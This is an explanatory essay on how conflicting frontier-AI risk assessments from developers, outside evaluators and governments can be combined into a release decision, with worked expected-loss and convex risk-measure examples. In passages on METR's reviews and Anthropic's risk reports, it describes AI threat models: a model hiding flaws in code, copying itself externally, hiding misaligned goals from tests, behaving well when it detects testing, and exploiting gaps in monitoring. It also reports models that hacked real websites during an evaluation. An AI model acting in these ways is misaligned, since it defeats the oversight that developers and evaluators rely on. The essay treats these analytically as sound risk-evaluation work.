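# Combining Conflicting AI Risk Assessments into One Deployment Decision

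## The deployment decision and a worked case

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system close to the limit of what such systems can currently do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the term "deployment decision" for the decision whether to release such a model to the public, be it as a standalone model, an application or a service. The company that built the model, outside research organisations and government institutes may all assess it beforehand. They may well disagree about how dangerous it is, but someone must still decide whether to release it. The problem of combining risk assessments is how to reach that one decision from several judgments, in particular without using a method that introduces contradictions of its own.

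In standard risk management, an organisation decides in advance how much risk it will accept, estimates the risk of its product, and may release the product if the estimate is within the limit. If it is not, the organisation adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. If no safeguard reduces the risk enough, it withholds or recalls the product. AI developers follow this scheme loosely. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers mostly set limits on what a model can do rather than on the risk of releasing it, and that companies respond differently when a limit is crossed.

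A developer can also release a model in degrees, opening it to everybody, to a few vetted customers, or to gradually widening groups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a single model that the company released in two forms in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The company must still decide whether to carry out each release plan, with its own safeguards and users, so a graded decision amounts to several yes-or-no decisions.

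### Who evaluates a model

The developer evaluates first because nobody else has the model yet. Anthropic tested, among other things, whether Mythos 5.1 could help people make chemical or biological weapons and whether it could automate AI research. The company concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low".

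OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, the planning of laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often saw only the final version, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is already using the model internally. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month, rather than tying the assessment to a model's release.

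In November 2026 OpenAI went further and took in staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as "embedded assessors" (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). How much they will be able to see is disputed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. So an outside evaluator generally works from less evidence than the developer, and that alone could lead them to different estimates.

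Governments also evaluate AI models, in the United States mostly by agreement with the companies. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A 2026 executive order added a classified test of hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered", and the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before the first release to trusted partners.

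Participation is voluntary, so the set of evaluators changes from one model to the next. Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part in Anthropic's pre-release testing until the company reportedly left it out for Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Two months later, the system card for Mythos 5.2 again included a section on the institute's tests, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

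A risk judgment can also come after release. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, worldwide. The think tank Third Way points out that the government acted because another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials, not because of a systematic evaluation. For the purpose of combining judgments, a decision to leave a model on the market is much like a decision to release it, except that some evidence from actual use is available.

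A developer may have three or more verdicts, and these can conflict only in part. METR (2026), for example, agreed with Anthropic that a certain risk was very low but found the company's evidence for this inadequate. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls on companies to embed several organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. None of the letter's five conditions concerns what a company should then do about the disagreement. The "aggregation" methods that Ziosi and colleagues survey in the risk-management literature combine several risks of one system (hacking, weapons, manipulation) into an overall profile, which is a different task from combining several evaluators' views of the same risk.

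### States, losses and probabilities

In this invented case, a developer has one model and one plan for releasing it. A *state of the world* is a complete description of what the release will lead to. Exactly one state will occur, and nobody knows beforehand which. The case has three possible states: no harm, a serious incident and a catastrophe.

The *loss* is a number for how bad a state is, and a higher number is worse. It is 0 for no harm, 10 for a serious incident and 1,000 for a catastrophe. The unit could be money, lives or a mixture of the two. Only the proportions matter, and here one catastrophe is as bad as a hundred serious incidents.

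A *probability model* gives each state a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. Three evaluators have examined the plan, and each has a probability model of its own: the developer (D), an outside evaluator (E) and a government institute (G). To get from a probability model to a single figure, the simplest way is the *expected loss*. Multiply the loss in each state by the probability of that state, and add up the results:

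expected loss = P(no harm) × 0 + P(serious incident) × 10 + P(catastrophe) × 1,000

For the developer this comes to 0.01 × 10 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. For the outside evaluator it is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5, and for the institute 0.95 + 5 = 5.95.

| Evaluator | No harm (loss 0) | Serious incident (loss 10) | Catastrophe (loss 1,000) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer D | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
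| Outside evaluator E | 94% | 5% | 1% | 10.5 |
| Government institute G | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 5.95 |

These numbers are fictitious and don't describe any real model or the views of any real company or institute. They are also more precise than much of what real evaluators provide. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer express a risk as a probability distribution, a score or just a word such as "moderate". A word alone isn't enough to compute an expected loss. The case therefore assumes that the evaluators have already assigned a probability to every state, which in practice they would first have to work out.

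### Where the three part ways

Turning a risk figure into a decision requires an *allowance*, the highest figure at which deployment still goes ahead. If the allowance is 5, the developer (D), at 1.1, accepts deployment, while E, at 10.5, and the institute (G), at 5.95, refuse. If the allowance is raised to 8, G also accepts and only E refuses, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model.

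All three refuse when the allowance is below 1.1 and accept when it is 10.5 or more, so a rule for combining their judgments matters only in between. In that range, the developer accepts and the outside evaluator refuses, while the institute accepts only from 5.95 upwards. A fairly modest change can move the case across one of these thresholds. The European code, for example, requires developers to keep a safety margin for whatever their assessments may have missed. A margin of 3 reduces an allowance of 8 to 5, which the institute would refuse.

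The evaluators also can't be given a fixed ranking from least to most worried. The institute thinks some harm is more likely than the outside evaluator does (10% against 6%), but the outside evaluator thinks a catastrophe is twice as likely as the institute does (1% against 0.5%). The outside evaluator's expected loss is higher only because the loss in a catastrophe is so large. If that loss were 90 instead of 1,000, both would have an expected loss of exactly 1.4, and below 90 the institute's would be higher. In all three models, catastrophe is the least likely state but supplies more than four fifths of the expected loss, so most of the argument is about small probabilities for which there is hardly any record.

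Waiting for outcomes would not do much to settle the disagreement either, so the decision has to be made while it stands. Suppose the developer goes ahead and no harm follows. D gave this outcome a probability of 98.9% and G gave it 90%, so the result favours D's model over G's by a factor of 98.9/90, or about 1.1. Even ten similar, independent releases without harm would raise the factor only to about 2.6. Harmful outcomes would distinguish the models more sharply, but everybody is trying to avoid them. A serious incident is 9.5 times as probable on G's model as on D's, and a catastrophe is ten times as probable on E's model as on D's.

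The case makes other simplifications. All three evaluators use the same losses and allowance, so they differ only in their probabilities, whereas real evaluators might also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. The losses leave out the model's benefits. The allowance has to account for these, since people who expect large benefits from a model will presumably tolerate more risk. It is also an open question who should set the allowance. Ziosi and colleagues observe that a public authority sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in aviation, while AI developers choose their own thresholds.

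Expected loss is an average. The actual loss from a release will be 0, 10 or 1,000, never 1.1 or 5.95. A certain loss of 10 has the same expected loss as a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and a 99% chance of losing nothing, but someone who would accept the first might reasonably refuse the second. A rule that turns an uncertain loss into one number is a *risk measure*, and the number is its *risk figure*. Expected loss is the simplest risk measure, and others give extra weight to the worst states.

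### Two meanings of "coherent"

In ordinary speech, a set of judgments is coherent if it contains no contradictions. Ziosi and colleagues use the word this way when they ask how developers can combine many sources of evidence into "coherent and decision-relevant risk models". A panel would be incoherent in this sense if it approved one release plan and refused another whose loss was lower in every state, because no probabilities could justify both decisions under the same allowance. In the worked case, each of the three evaluators has probabilities that add up to 100% and applies the same test, so any contradiction must come from the rule that combines their assessments.

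In the mathematical theory of risk, a risk measure is called coherent if it satisfies a short list of axioms. One of them is that the risk figure doubles when every loss doubles. Expected loss satisfies this axiom. Doubling the losses to 0, 20 and 2,000 also doubles the three expected losses, to 2.2, 21 and 11.9.

Neither property implies the other. Someone may think that a catastrophe twice as large is more than twice as risky, because a society can recover from the smaller one but might not recover from the larger. A risk measure built on that view violates the doubling axiom, so it is not coherent in the technical sense, but it is not self-contradictory. Conversely, a panel's decisions may contradict one another even if every member uses a coherent risk measure. From here on, "coherent" has only its technical meaning, and "consistent" means free from self-contradiction.

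### Four ways to combine the judgments

There are four kinds of candidate rules. An averaging rule takes a weighted average of the evaluators' probabilities or risk figures and compares the result with the allowance. The worst-case rule compares the evaluators' highest risk figure with the allowance. A sharing rule splits the loss among several parties, each of which applies its own risk measure to its share, and looks for the split with the lowest total risk. A voting rule lets each evaluator make the comparison separately and then counts the votes to accept or refuse. Some evaluators may have a veto.

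## What evaluators disagree about and who decides today

All four kinds of rule start from judgments that already conflict. In the worked case, the developer (D) gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and the outside evaluator (E) gives it 1%, and a combining rule takes these figures as given. But evaluators can disagree for different reasons, and they can resolve some disagreements by discussing their assessments before anyone applies a rule.

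### Four sources of disagreement

Two evaluators may disagree because they have *different evidence*. The developer might have months of records of how its own staff used the model, while the outside evaluator has had two weeks with a nearly finished version. The decision-maker can test whether this explains the disagreement by showing each evaluator the other's evidence and checking whether their new assessments agree.

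Evaluators may also have *different probability models*, and so draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose that a catastrophe happens if and only if the AI has a hidden dangerous goal, and that D and E both start with a 1% probability that it does. They then watch the AI pass a test for such goals, which a harmless AI always passes. D believes that the test catches nine out of ten dangerous AIs. Out of 1,000 comparable AIs, 990 harmless ones and one dangerous one would then pass, so D's probability falls to about 0.1%. E believes that a dangerous AI would recognise the test and behave well during it. All 1,000 would then pass, so E's probability stays at 1%. D and E now have the figures from the worked case, although they saw the same evidence. Evaluators can recognise this kind of disagreement because it remains after they have shared all their evidence, and they can trace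 it to a question such as "How often would a dangerous AI pass this test?"

Evaluators may also *value harms differently*. If D adopted all of E's probabilities but counted a catastrophe as 400 instead of 1,000, its expected loss would be 0.05 × 10 + 0.01 × 400 = 4.5. With an allowance of 5, D would still accept the release that E, at 10.5, refuses. One can recognise this difference by asking each evaluator how many serious incidents, all certain to happen, would be as bad as one certain catastrophe. D would answer 40 and E would answer 100.

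Finally, they may use *different definitions or thresholds*. One evaluator may call a 1% risk "low" while another calls it "moderate", or both may arrive at an expected loss of 5.95 when one allows 5 and the other 8. The test is to ask both for a number for the same precisely described event over the same period. If the numbers match, the evaluators disagree only about the label or the limit.

Most real disagreements probably have more than one source, but the sources are worth separating because they need different treatment. Only a lasting difference between probability models calls for a rule that combines probabilities. Such a rule can't determine how many serious incidents would be as bad as one catastrophe, and evaluators who say "low" and "moderate" don't need a compromise if they both mean 1%.

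Public disagreements about AI risk seem to be mostly about causes. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used several language models to break arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises, which were sorted into definitions, facts, causes and moral values. Speakers who disagreed about whether AI threatens human survival differed mainly in their causal premises. Some thought that designers determine how a complex system behaves, while others thought that its behaviour emerges in ways nobody designed. Speakers who disagreed about jobs differed over whether theories drawn from earlier technologies still apply. Moral values played little part in either dispute. These speakers were discussing AI in general, and people who assess one particular model under one company's rules may well disagree more about evidence and thresholds.

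### Aumann's theorem and why evidence should come first

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same *prior* and update by conditional probability on what each learns, their resulting probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are *common knowledge*. Having the same prior means assigning the same probabilities to everything before either person sees any private evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know the two figures, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

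To prove this, let M be the smallest event that is common knowledge between D and E, and suppose it is common knowledge that D gives a catastrophe the probability *q* and E gives it the probability *r*. D's evidence divides M into pieces, each made up of states that D can't tell apart. D's probability must be *q* in every piece, or it would not be common knowledge that it is *q*, so the probability in M as a whole is also *q*. By the same argument with E's pieces, the probability in M as a whole is *r*. D and E have the same prior, which gives a catastrophe only one probability within M, so *q* and *r* are equal.

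So if two evaluators openly stick to different probabilities for the same event, at least one condition fails. An evaluator may have updated wrongly or reported a probability other than their own, but often the two have different priors. A prior includes assumptions about how evidence comes about, as well as the starting probability of the event. D and E both began with a 1% probability of a dangerous goal, but they disagreed from the start about how often a dangerous AI would pass the test. They can therefore keep disagreeing without either making a mistake.

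Even when evaluators share a prior, as the theorem assumes, they can gain by exchanging evidence as well as probabilities. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that two such people will agree after a finite number of rounds if they keep announcing updated probabilities and each has only finitely many possible pieces of evidence. But the probability they agree on may be much worse than the one their joint evidence supports. Suppose a safeguard has two independent switches, each equally likely to be up or down, and fails exactly when they are in different positions. D has looked at one switch and E at the other. Whatever position each saw, both give failure a probability of 50%. They agree at once, and could repeat "50%" forever without learning anything. If they tell each other the positions they saw, both will know whether the safeguard fails.

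Combining opinions without their evidence can also hide how strong the evidence is. Suppose D and E again start at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and each runs a separate test. Both tests give a result that is ten times as likely for a dangerous AI as for a harmless one. Each evaluator now has odds of 10 to 99, a probability of 9.2%, so their average is also 9.2%. But if the tests are independent, the two results together multiply the odds by 100, giving 100 to 99, or just over 50%. If D and E had instead looked at the results of the same test, 9.2% would be right. Anyone who receives only the two opinions sees 9.2% twice in both situations and can't tell them apart.

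Sharing all the evidence has drawbacks. It may reveal trade secrets or instructions for making a weapon, and an evaluator that reads the developer's analysis first may look only where the developer looked. The evaluator can guard against the second problem by recording its own risk estimate before exchanging evidence.

### Agreement on the rating, disagreement about the reasons

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed public records of one evaluator checking another. In March 2026 METR examined the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage, meaning actions of its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had described eight routes to a catastrophe, such as the AI hiding flaws in code to help future misaligned models, or copying itself to outside computers.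 METR fully agreed that five of the routes added little risk, but only "mostly" agreed about the other three (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

METR had two main objections. The first was that good test results mean less if the model can tell it is being tested. This is a milder form of the dispute between D and E, and it concerns how to interpret the evidence. The second, which more evidence could resolve, was that Anthropic had little evidence on the upper limit of what the model could do by itself and relied mainly on a small survey of its employees.

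During the review, METR read the unredacted report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers narrowed their disagreement. For example, METR had doubted whether Anthropic had properly checked that its training tasks did not reward the model for seeking power. Anthropic described how it had scanned the tasks, and said that the scan had failed for 4% of them but staff had looked at those by hand. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

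Other answers increased the disagreement. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was much like its predecessor and so unlikely to have new dangerous goals. After learning privately how the training had changed and looking at its own measurements, METR decided that the two models were too different for this argument to offer much reassurance. In another answer, Anthropic disclosed that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had flaws, and that the model was probably less able than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes. Sharing evidence should therefore leave evaluators better informed, but it won't necessarily bring them closer to agreement.

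In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic again relied on a survey of staff. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, the wording could sway the answers, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on material from the March review, including a draft of Anthropic's internal critique of its own sabotage report.

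The timing of this evidence matters for a release decision. In March, too, METR said that it would be less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so METR's agreement in spring doesn't show that it would have agreed at the time of release. Its remark in the May review about the report's evidence suggests that it might not have agreed on one of the two risks. A record of only the final ratings would show both cases as unanimous.

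### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It describes the company's models as of July 15, 2026, including the unreleased Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

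Anthropic had also made its argument more formal. It defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that safeguards fail to prevent. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, the company splits this into three parts and adds them up:

risk = harm by the eight known routes + harm by other routes + harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose

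The first two parts cover misalignment that arises without anybody intending it. For the eight known routes, Anthropic makes a further division into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in special ones. The harm from each kind is a product:

harm = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm which nobody prevents

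This is an expected loss like those in the worked case, except that words replace most of the numbers, which makes the harms hard to add up. For example, unknown widespread misalignment is "very unlikely", and the harm from known misalignment is "low". Anthropic concluded that harm by the eight routes was very low, but rated the risk as "low" out of caution. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the company's remark that its arguments would probably still support "very low" overall. Anthropic rates the harm from engineered misalignment as "low", and a sum of harms can't be smaller than one of its parts. Evidently, a single evaluator can run into consistency problems even before its view is combined with another's.

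Mowshowitz leans towards "medium". It is hard to tell how much he and Anthropic disagree because, as he points out, nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". Anthropic later changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low", but without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the company now thinks a catastrophe is twice or ten times as likely as it did before.

But some of their disagreement is clearly about probability models. Anthropic argues, for example, that a model trying to do harm would probably make several attempts, many of them where the company was watching, and that the company would notice at least one and intervene. Suppose monitoring has a 25% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. The chance of catching at least one of ten attempts is then 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. This result depends on the assumption of independence. If the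 AI can work out where nobody is looking and makes all ten attempts there, the chance is zero. Anthropic concedes in the report that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in the company's monitoring.

Mowshowitz is also sceptical because Anthropic missed a problem until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. During an evaluation, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Both sides have this evidence, but they differ in how much they infer from one missed problem about the chance of noticing another.

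In October METR published a short review of the misalignment chapter, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes their verdict as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. Anthropic and METR again gave the same rating, but a decision-maker shouldn't count this as two independent findings, because METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence and added no new tests.

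The November review, which covered the chapter on automated research, drew on far more information. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

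The threshold is reached when AI's automation of research doubles the pace of AI progress, compared with the time before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic believed that its models were speeding up research but had not yet doubled the pace. This is hard to judge because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without the models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress has gone from 1 unit a year to 2.3. Someone who attributes 0.4 of the increase to better hardware and more staff concludes that AI has raised the pace to 1.9 times the old one, below the threshold. Someone who attributes only 0.2 to them gets 2.1, above the threshold.

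METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, supports the view that this disagreement is about interpretation. Much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible readings, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Even generous sharing of evidence did not settle the question in this case.

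Both evaluators rated the risk as low, so they conflict under a rule that depends on the threshold but not under one that compares risk figures. Anthropic considers the threshold a warning, well short of proof that the danger has arrived. The conflict still has practical consequences, because the company planned to have certain protections in place by the time its models reached the threshold, including much stronger security and complete, centrally kept logs of its AI development. If METR's suspicion is right, these protections were due by July. Mowshowitz thinks the company was not close to completing them.

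Other evaluators can't easily check who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this to avoid helping rival developers, which is understandable, but a government institute that reads the published version gets METR's opinion and little of the evidence behind it.

### Who decides

METR gave all its verdicts when the models were already in use, so the verdicts could not determine whether they were released. The developer makes that decision and can refuse a release without an outside verdict, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Anthropic also had no plans to release Model 2, but such a refusal doesn't necessarily show how dangerous a company thinks its model is. Mowshowitz lists several possible reasons: Model 2 may be specialised for Anthropic's own work, it may be too dangerous for the public,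 or its release might help competitors.

Using a model only inside the company is also a kind of deployment. Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before its staff could use it widely, and began with a limited group in a better-controlled setting. This review was much shorter than the one for a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among senior people. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can ask for an outside review of a risk report but had not done so by the August report.

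The developer also writes the thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. In the August report, Anthropic revised the wording of its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz expects companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat it as crossed if a model is obviously dangerous in a way the wording missed. He thinks companies should sometimes be able to relax a rule, because otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he wants them to need much better reasons than they do now, especially when a release is waiting. A developer who can change the allowance after seeing everyone's risk figures can get the decision it wants from almost any rule for combining them.

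In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of how often outside findings change what companies do. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were unfavourable findings about a particular model or developer that might count as a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks. They judged 179 of the 211 to be significant risks by criteria set in advance. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

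The 86% figure may overstate how often companies failed to respond. A response counted only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and credited the evaluator's finding for it. This excludes companies that fixed the problem quietly, fixed it publicly without mentioning the evaluator, or studied the finding and rejected it for good reasons. It also excludes replies like Anthropic's to METR in March, which settled several objections by supplying more information rather than by adding safeguards or restrictions. The 25 responses counted among the 179 findings are therefore a minimum, and the true number could be a good deal higher.

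If a company neither acts on a finding nor explains why not, outsiders can't tell whether it disagreed with the evidence, judged the harm acceptable or ignored the finding. The Belfer Center paper compares AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and for checking that a company has dealt with them.

A company could at least publish the disagreement. STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, includes an invented example of how a developer might record a dissent. Readers of a published dissent learn that the conclusion was contested, but not how much weight the dissent had, or should have had, in the decision.

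The laws in force or about to take effect also deal mainly with disclosure. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state how far these evaluators were involved for each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois goes further and will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer could meet all these requirements and still release a model that an outside evaluator considers too dangerous.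 The audits may also add another opinion to those the developer already has.

The European code of practice comes closest to addressing the question. A developer that signs it must state whether outside parties, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead with a model and, if they do, describe the process. The code lets the developer choose that process, and also allows it to answer that outside parties have no influence.

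## Convex risk measures

Expected loss is one of infinitely many risk measures, and some of the others behave oddly. Mathematicians in finance have tried to narrow the choice by listing the properties a reasonable risk measure should have. They wanted to know how much capital a bank must hold against its possible losses, so they measured risk in money.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, called a risk measure coherent if it has four particular properties. David Heath, one of the four authors, soon relaxed these requirements. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, and Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, independently did the same. The result is the wider class of convex risk measures. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, point out that the statistician Peter Huber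 had already defined coherent measures under the name "upper expectations", and that actuaries had already studied convex rules for setting insurance premiums.

### The axioms

X is the loss from a release plan, and ρ(X) is the plan's risk figure. Releasing nothing results in a loss of 0 in every state and has a risk figure of 0.

*Monotonicity* means that if plan X loses at least as much as plan Y in every state, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y). If the developer adds a safeguard that reduces the loss from a serious incident from 10 to 6 and changes nothing else, no evaluator's figure can rise. So a panel with one monotone measure and one allowance can't approve the plan without the safeguard and reject the plan with it.

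*Translation* concerns losses that are certain. If a plan's loss goes up by the same amount *m* in every state, its risk figure goes up by *m*:

ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) + m

If the release were certain to cause 2 more units of harm in every scenario, the developer's expected loss would rise from 1.1 to 3.1. This axiom puts risk figures in the same unit as losses. It also lets banks interpret ρ(X) as the amount of capital that makes a risky position acceptable.

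*Convexity* concerns mixtures. A company could serve all its customers with model A, all of them with model B, or half with each. If the harm in every state is proportional to the number of customers, then the loss from the half-and-half plan is, in every state, the average of the losses from the other two plans. The axiom requires that the risk figure of such a mixture is no higher than the average of the two risk figures. For any weight λ between 0 and 1:

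ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y)

In other words, diversification must not increase the risk figure.

A measure that satisfies these three axioms is convex. It is also coherent if it satisfies *scaling*, the general form of the doubling axiom: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for every positive λ. Föllmer and Schied dropped this axiom because risk can grow faster than size. For example, ten times as many shares may be more than ten times as hard to sell in a crisis. Artzner and colleagues had required both scaling and *subadditivity*, which means that the risk of two plans carried out together is at most the sum of their separate risks. Subadditivity and convexity are equivalent for any measure that satisfies scaling.

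### Acceptance sets

An evaluator's *acceptance set* contains all the plans that it would accept, which are those with a risk figure no higher than the allowance. Anyone who knows the risk measure and the allowance can work out this set. The reverse is also true. Take any plan and ask how large a sure loss one could add to it before the evaluator refused. By the translation axiom, the evaluator accepts X + m exactly when ρ(X) + m is at most the allowance, so

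ρ(X) = allowance − largest sure loss that the evaluator would still accept on top of X

With an allowance of 5, the developer (D) would accept the plan with up to 3.9 units of extra loss, so its figure is 5 − 3.9 = 1.1. The outside evaluator (E) would accept the plan only if every loss fell by at least 5.5. Its largest acceptable extra loss is therefore −5.5, and its figure is 5 − (−5.5) = 10.5.

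A government institute that wants to keep its risk measure secret will still reveal it by answering yes or no to enough variations of a plan. The answers also show whether the measure is convex. If the institute accepts two plans but refuses a mixture of them, the measure is not convex.

### Two cautious measures

*Expected shortfall* is the average loss across a stated share of the worst cases, here the worst 1%. In D's model, a catastrophe has a probability of 0.1%, so catastrophes make up a tenth of the worst 1% and serious incidents make up the rest. The expected shortfall is therefore 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 10 = 109. In the institute's model (G), catastrophes make up half of the worst 1%, which gives 505. In E's model, they make up all of it, which gives 1,000.

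The *entropic risk measure* takes account of all cases but weights large losses exponentially. It has one parameter, the tolerance θ, in the same unit as the losses:

ρ(X) = θ × ln(expected value of e^(X/θ))

With a tolerance of 1,000, the losses of 0, 10 and 1,000 become e⁰ = 1, e^0.01 ≈ 1.01 and e¹ ≈ 2.72. Their average under D's probabilities is about 1.00182. Its logarithm is 0.00182, and multiplying by 1,000 gives 1.8. As the tolerance increases from very low to very high, the measure falls from near the greatest possible loss to near the expected loss.

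| Evaluator | Expected loss | Expected shortfall, worst 1% | Entropic, tolerance 1,000 | Entropic, tolerance 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer D | 1.1 | 109 | 1.8 | 27.6 |
| Outside evaluator E | 10.5 | 1,000 | 17.5 | 181 |
| Government institute G | 5.95 | 505 | 9.5 | 111 |

All four measures rank the evaluators in the same order, but the choice of measure can change the decision. With an allowance of 8, the institute accepts the plan under expected loss but refuses it under the entropic measure with a tolerance of 1,000. Even the developer would refuse it under expected shortfall, so it makes little sense to set an allowance before choosing the measure.

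When evaluators use different measures, the one who sees less risk can also appear to see more. If D reports its expected shortfall of 109 and E reports its expected loss of 10.5, D appears far more worried, even though E thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely.

Expected shortfall also fails to reflect some increases in risk. E's figure is already at the maximum of 1,000, so it would not change if E raised its probability of a catastrophe from 1% to 20%, while the entropic figure would keep rising.

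### Value-at-risk and diversification

Banks long relied on a simpler measure, *value-at-risk*. At the 1% level, it is the smallest amount that the loss has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. In the worked case it is 10 for all three evaluators, because each puts the chance of a loss above 0 at more than 1% and the chance of a loss above 10 at no more than 1%. It does not reflect their tenfold disagreement about a catastrophe, since it does not depend on how bad the rarest outcomes are. It can also jump with a small change in probability. If E raised its probability of a catastrophe from 1% to 1.01%, its value-at-risk would go from 10 to 1,000.

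Value-at-risk also violates convexity. Suppose that models A and B each have a 0.8% chance of a failure that costs 1,000 if all customers use the model, and that they never fail together. The value-at-risk of each is 0, because 0.8% is below the chosen probability of 1%. If half the customers use A and half use B, there is a 1.6% chance of losing 500, so the value-at-risk rises to 500. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, show that this can happen with any two events that are each below the chosen probability but together above it. Expected shortfall behaves better here, falling from 800 for each model alone to 500 for the mixture.

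### Caution as a set of weighted models

Föllmer and Schied proved that when there are finitely many states, every convex risk measure can be written as

ρ(X) = maximum over all probability models Q of [expected loss under Q − α(Q)]

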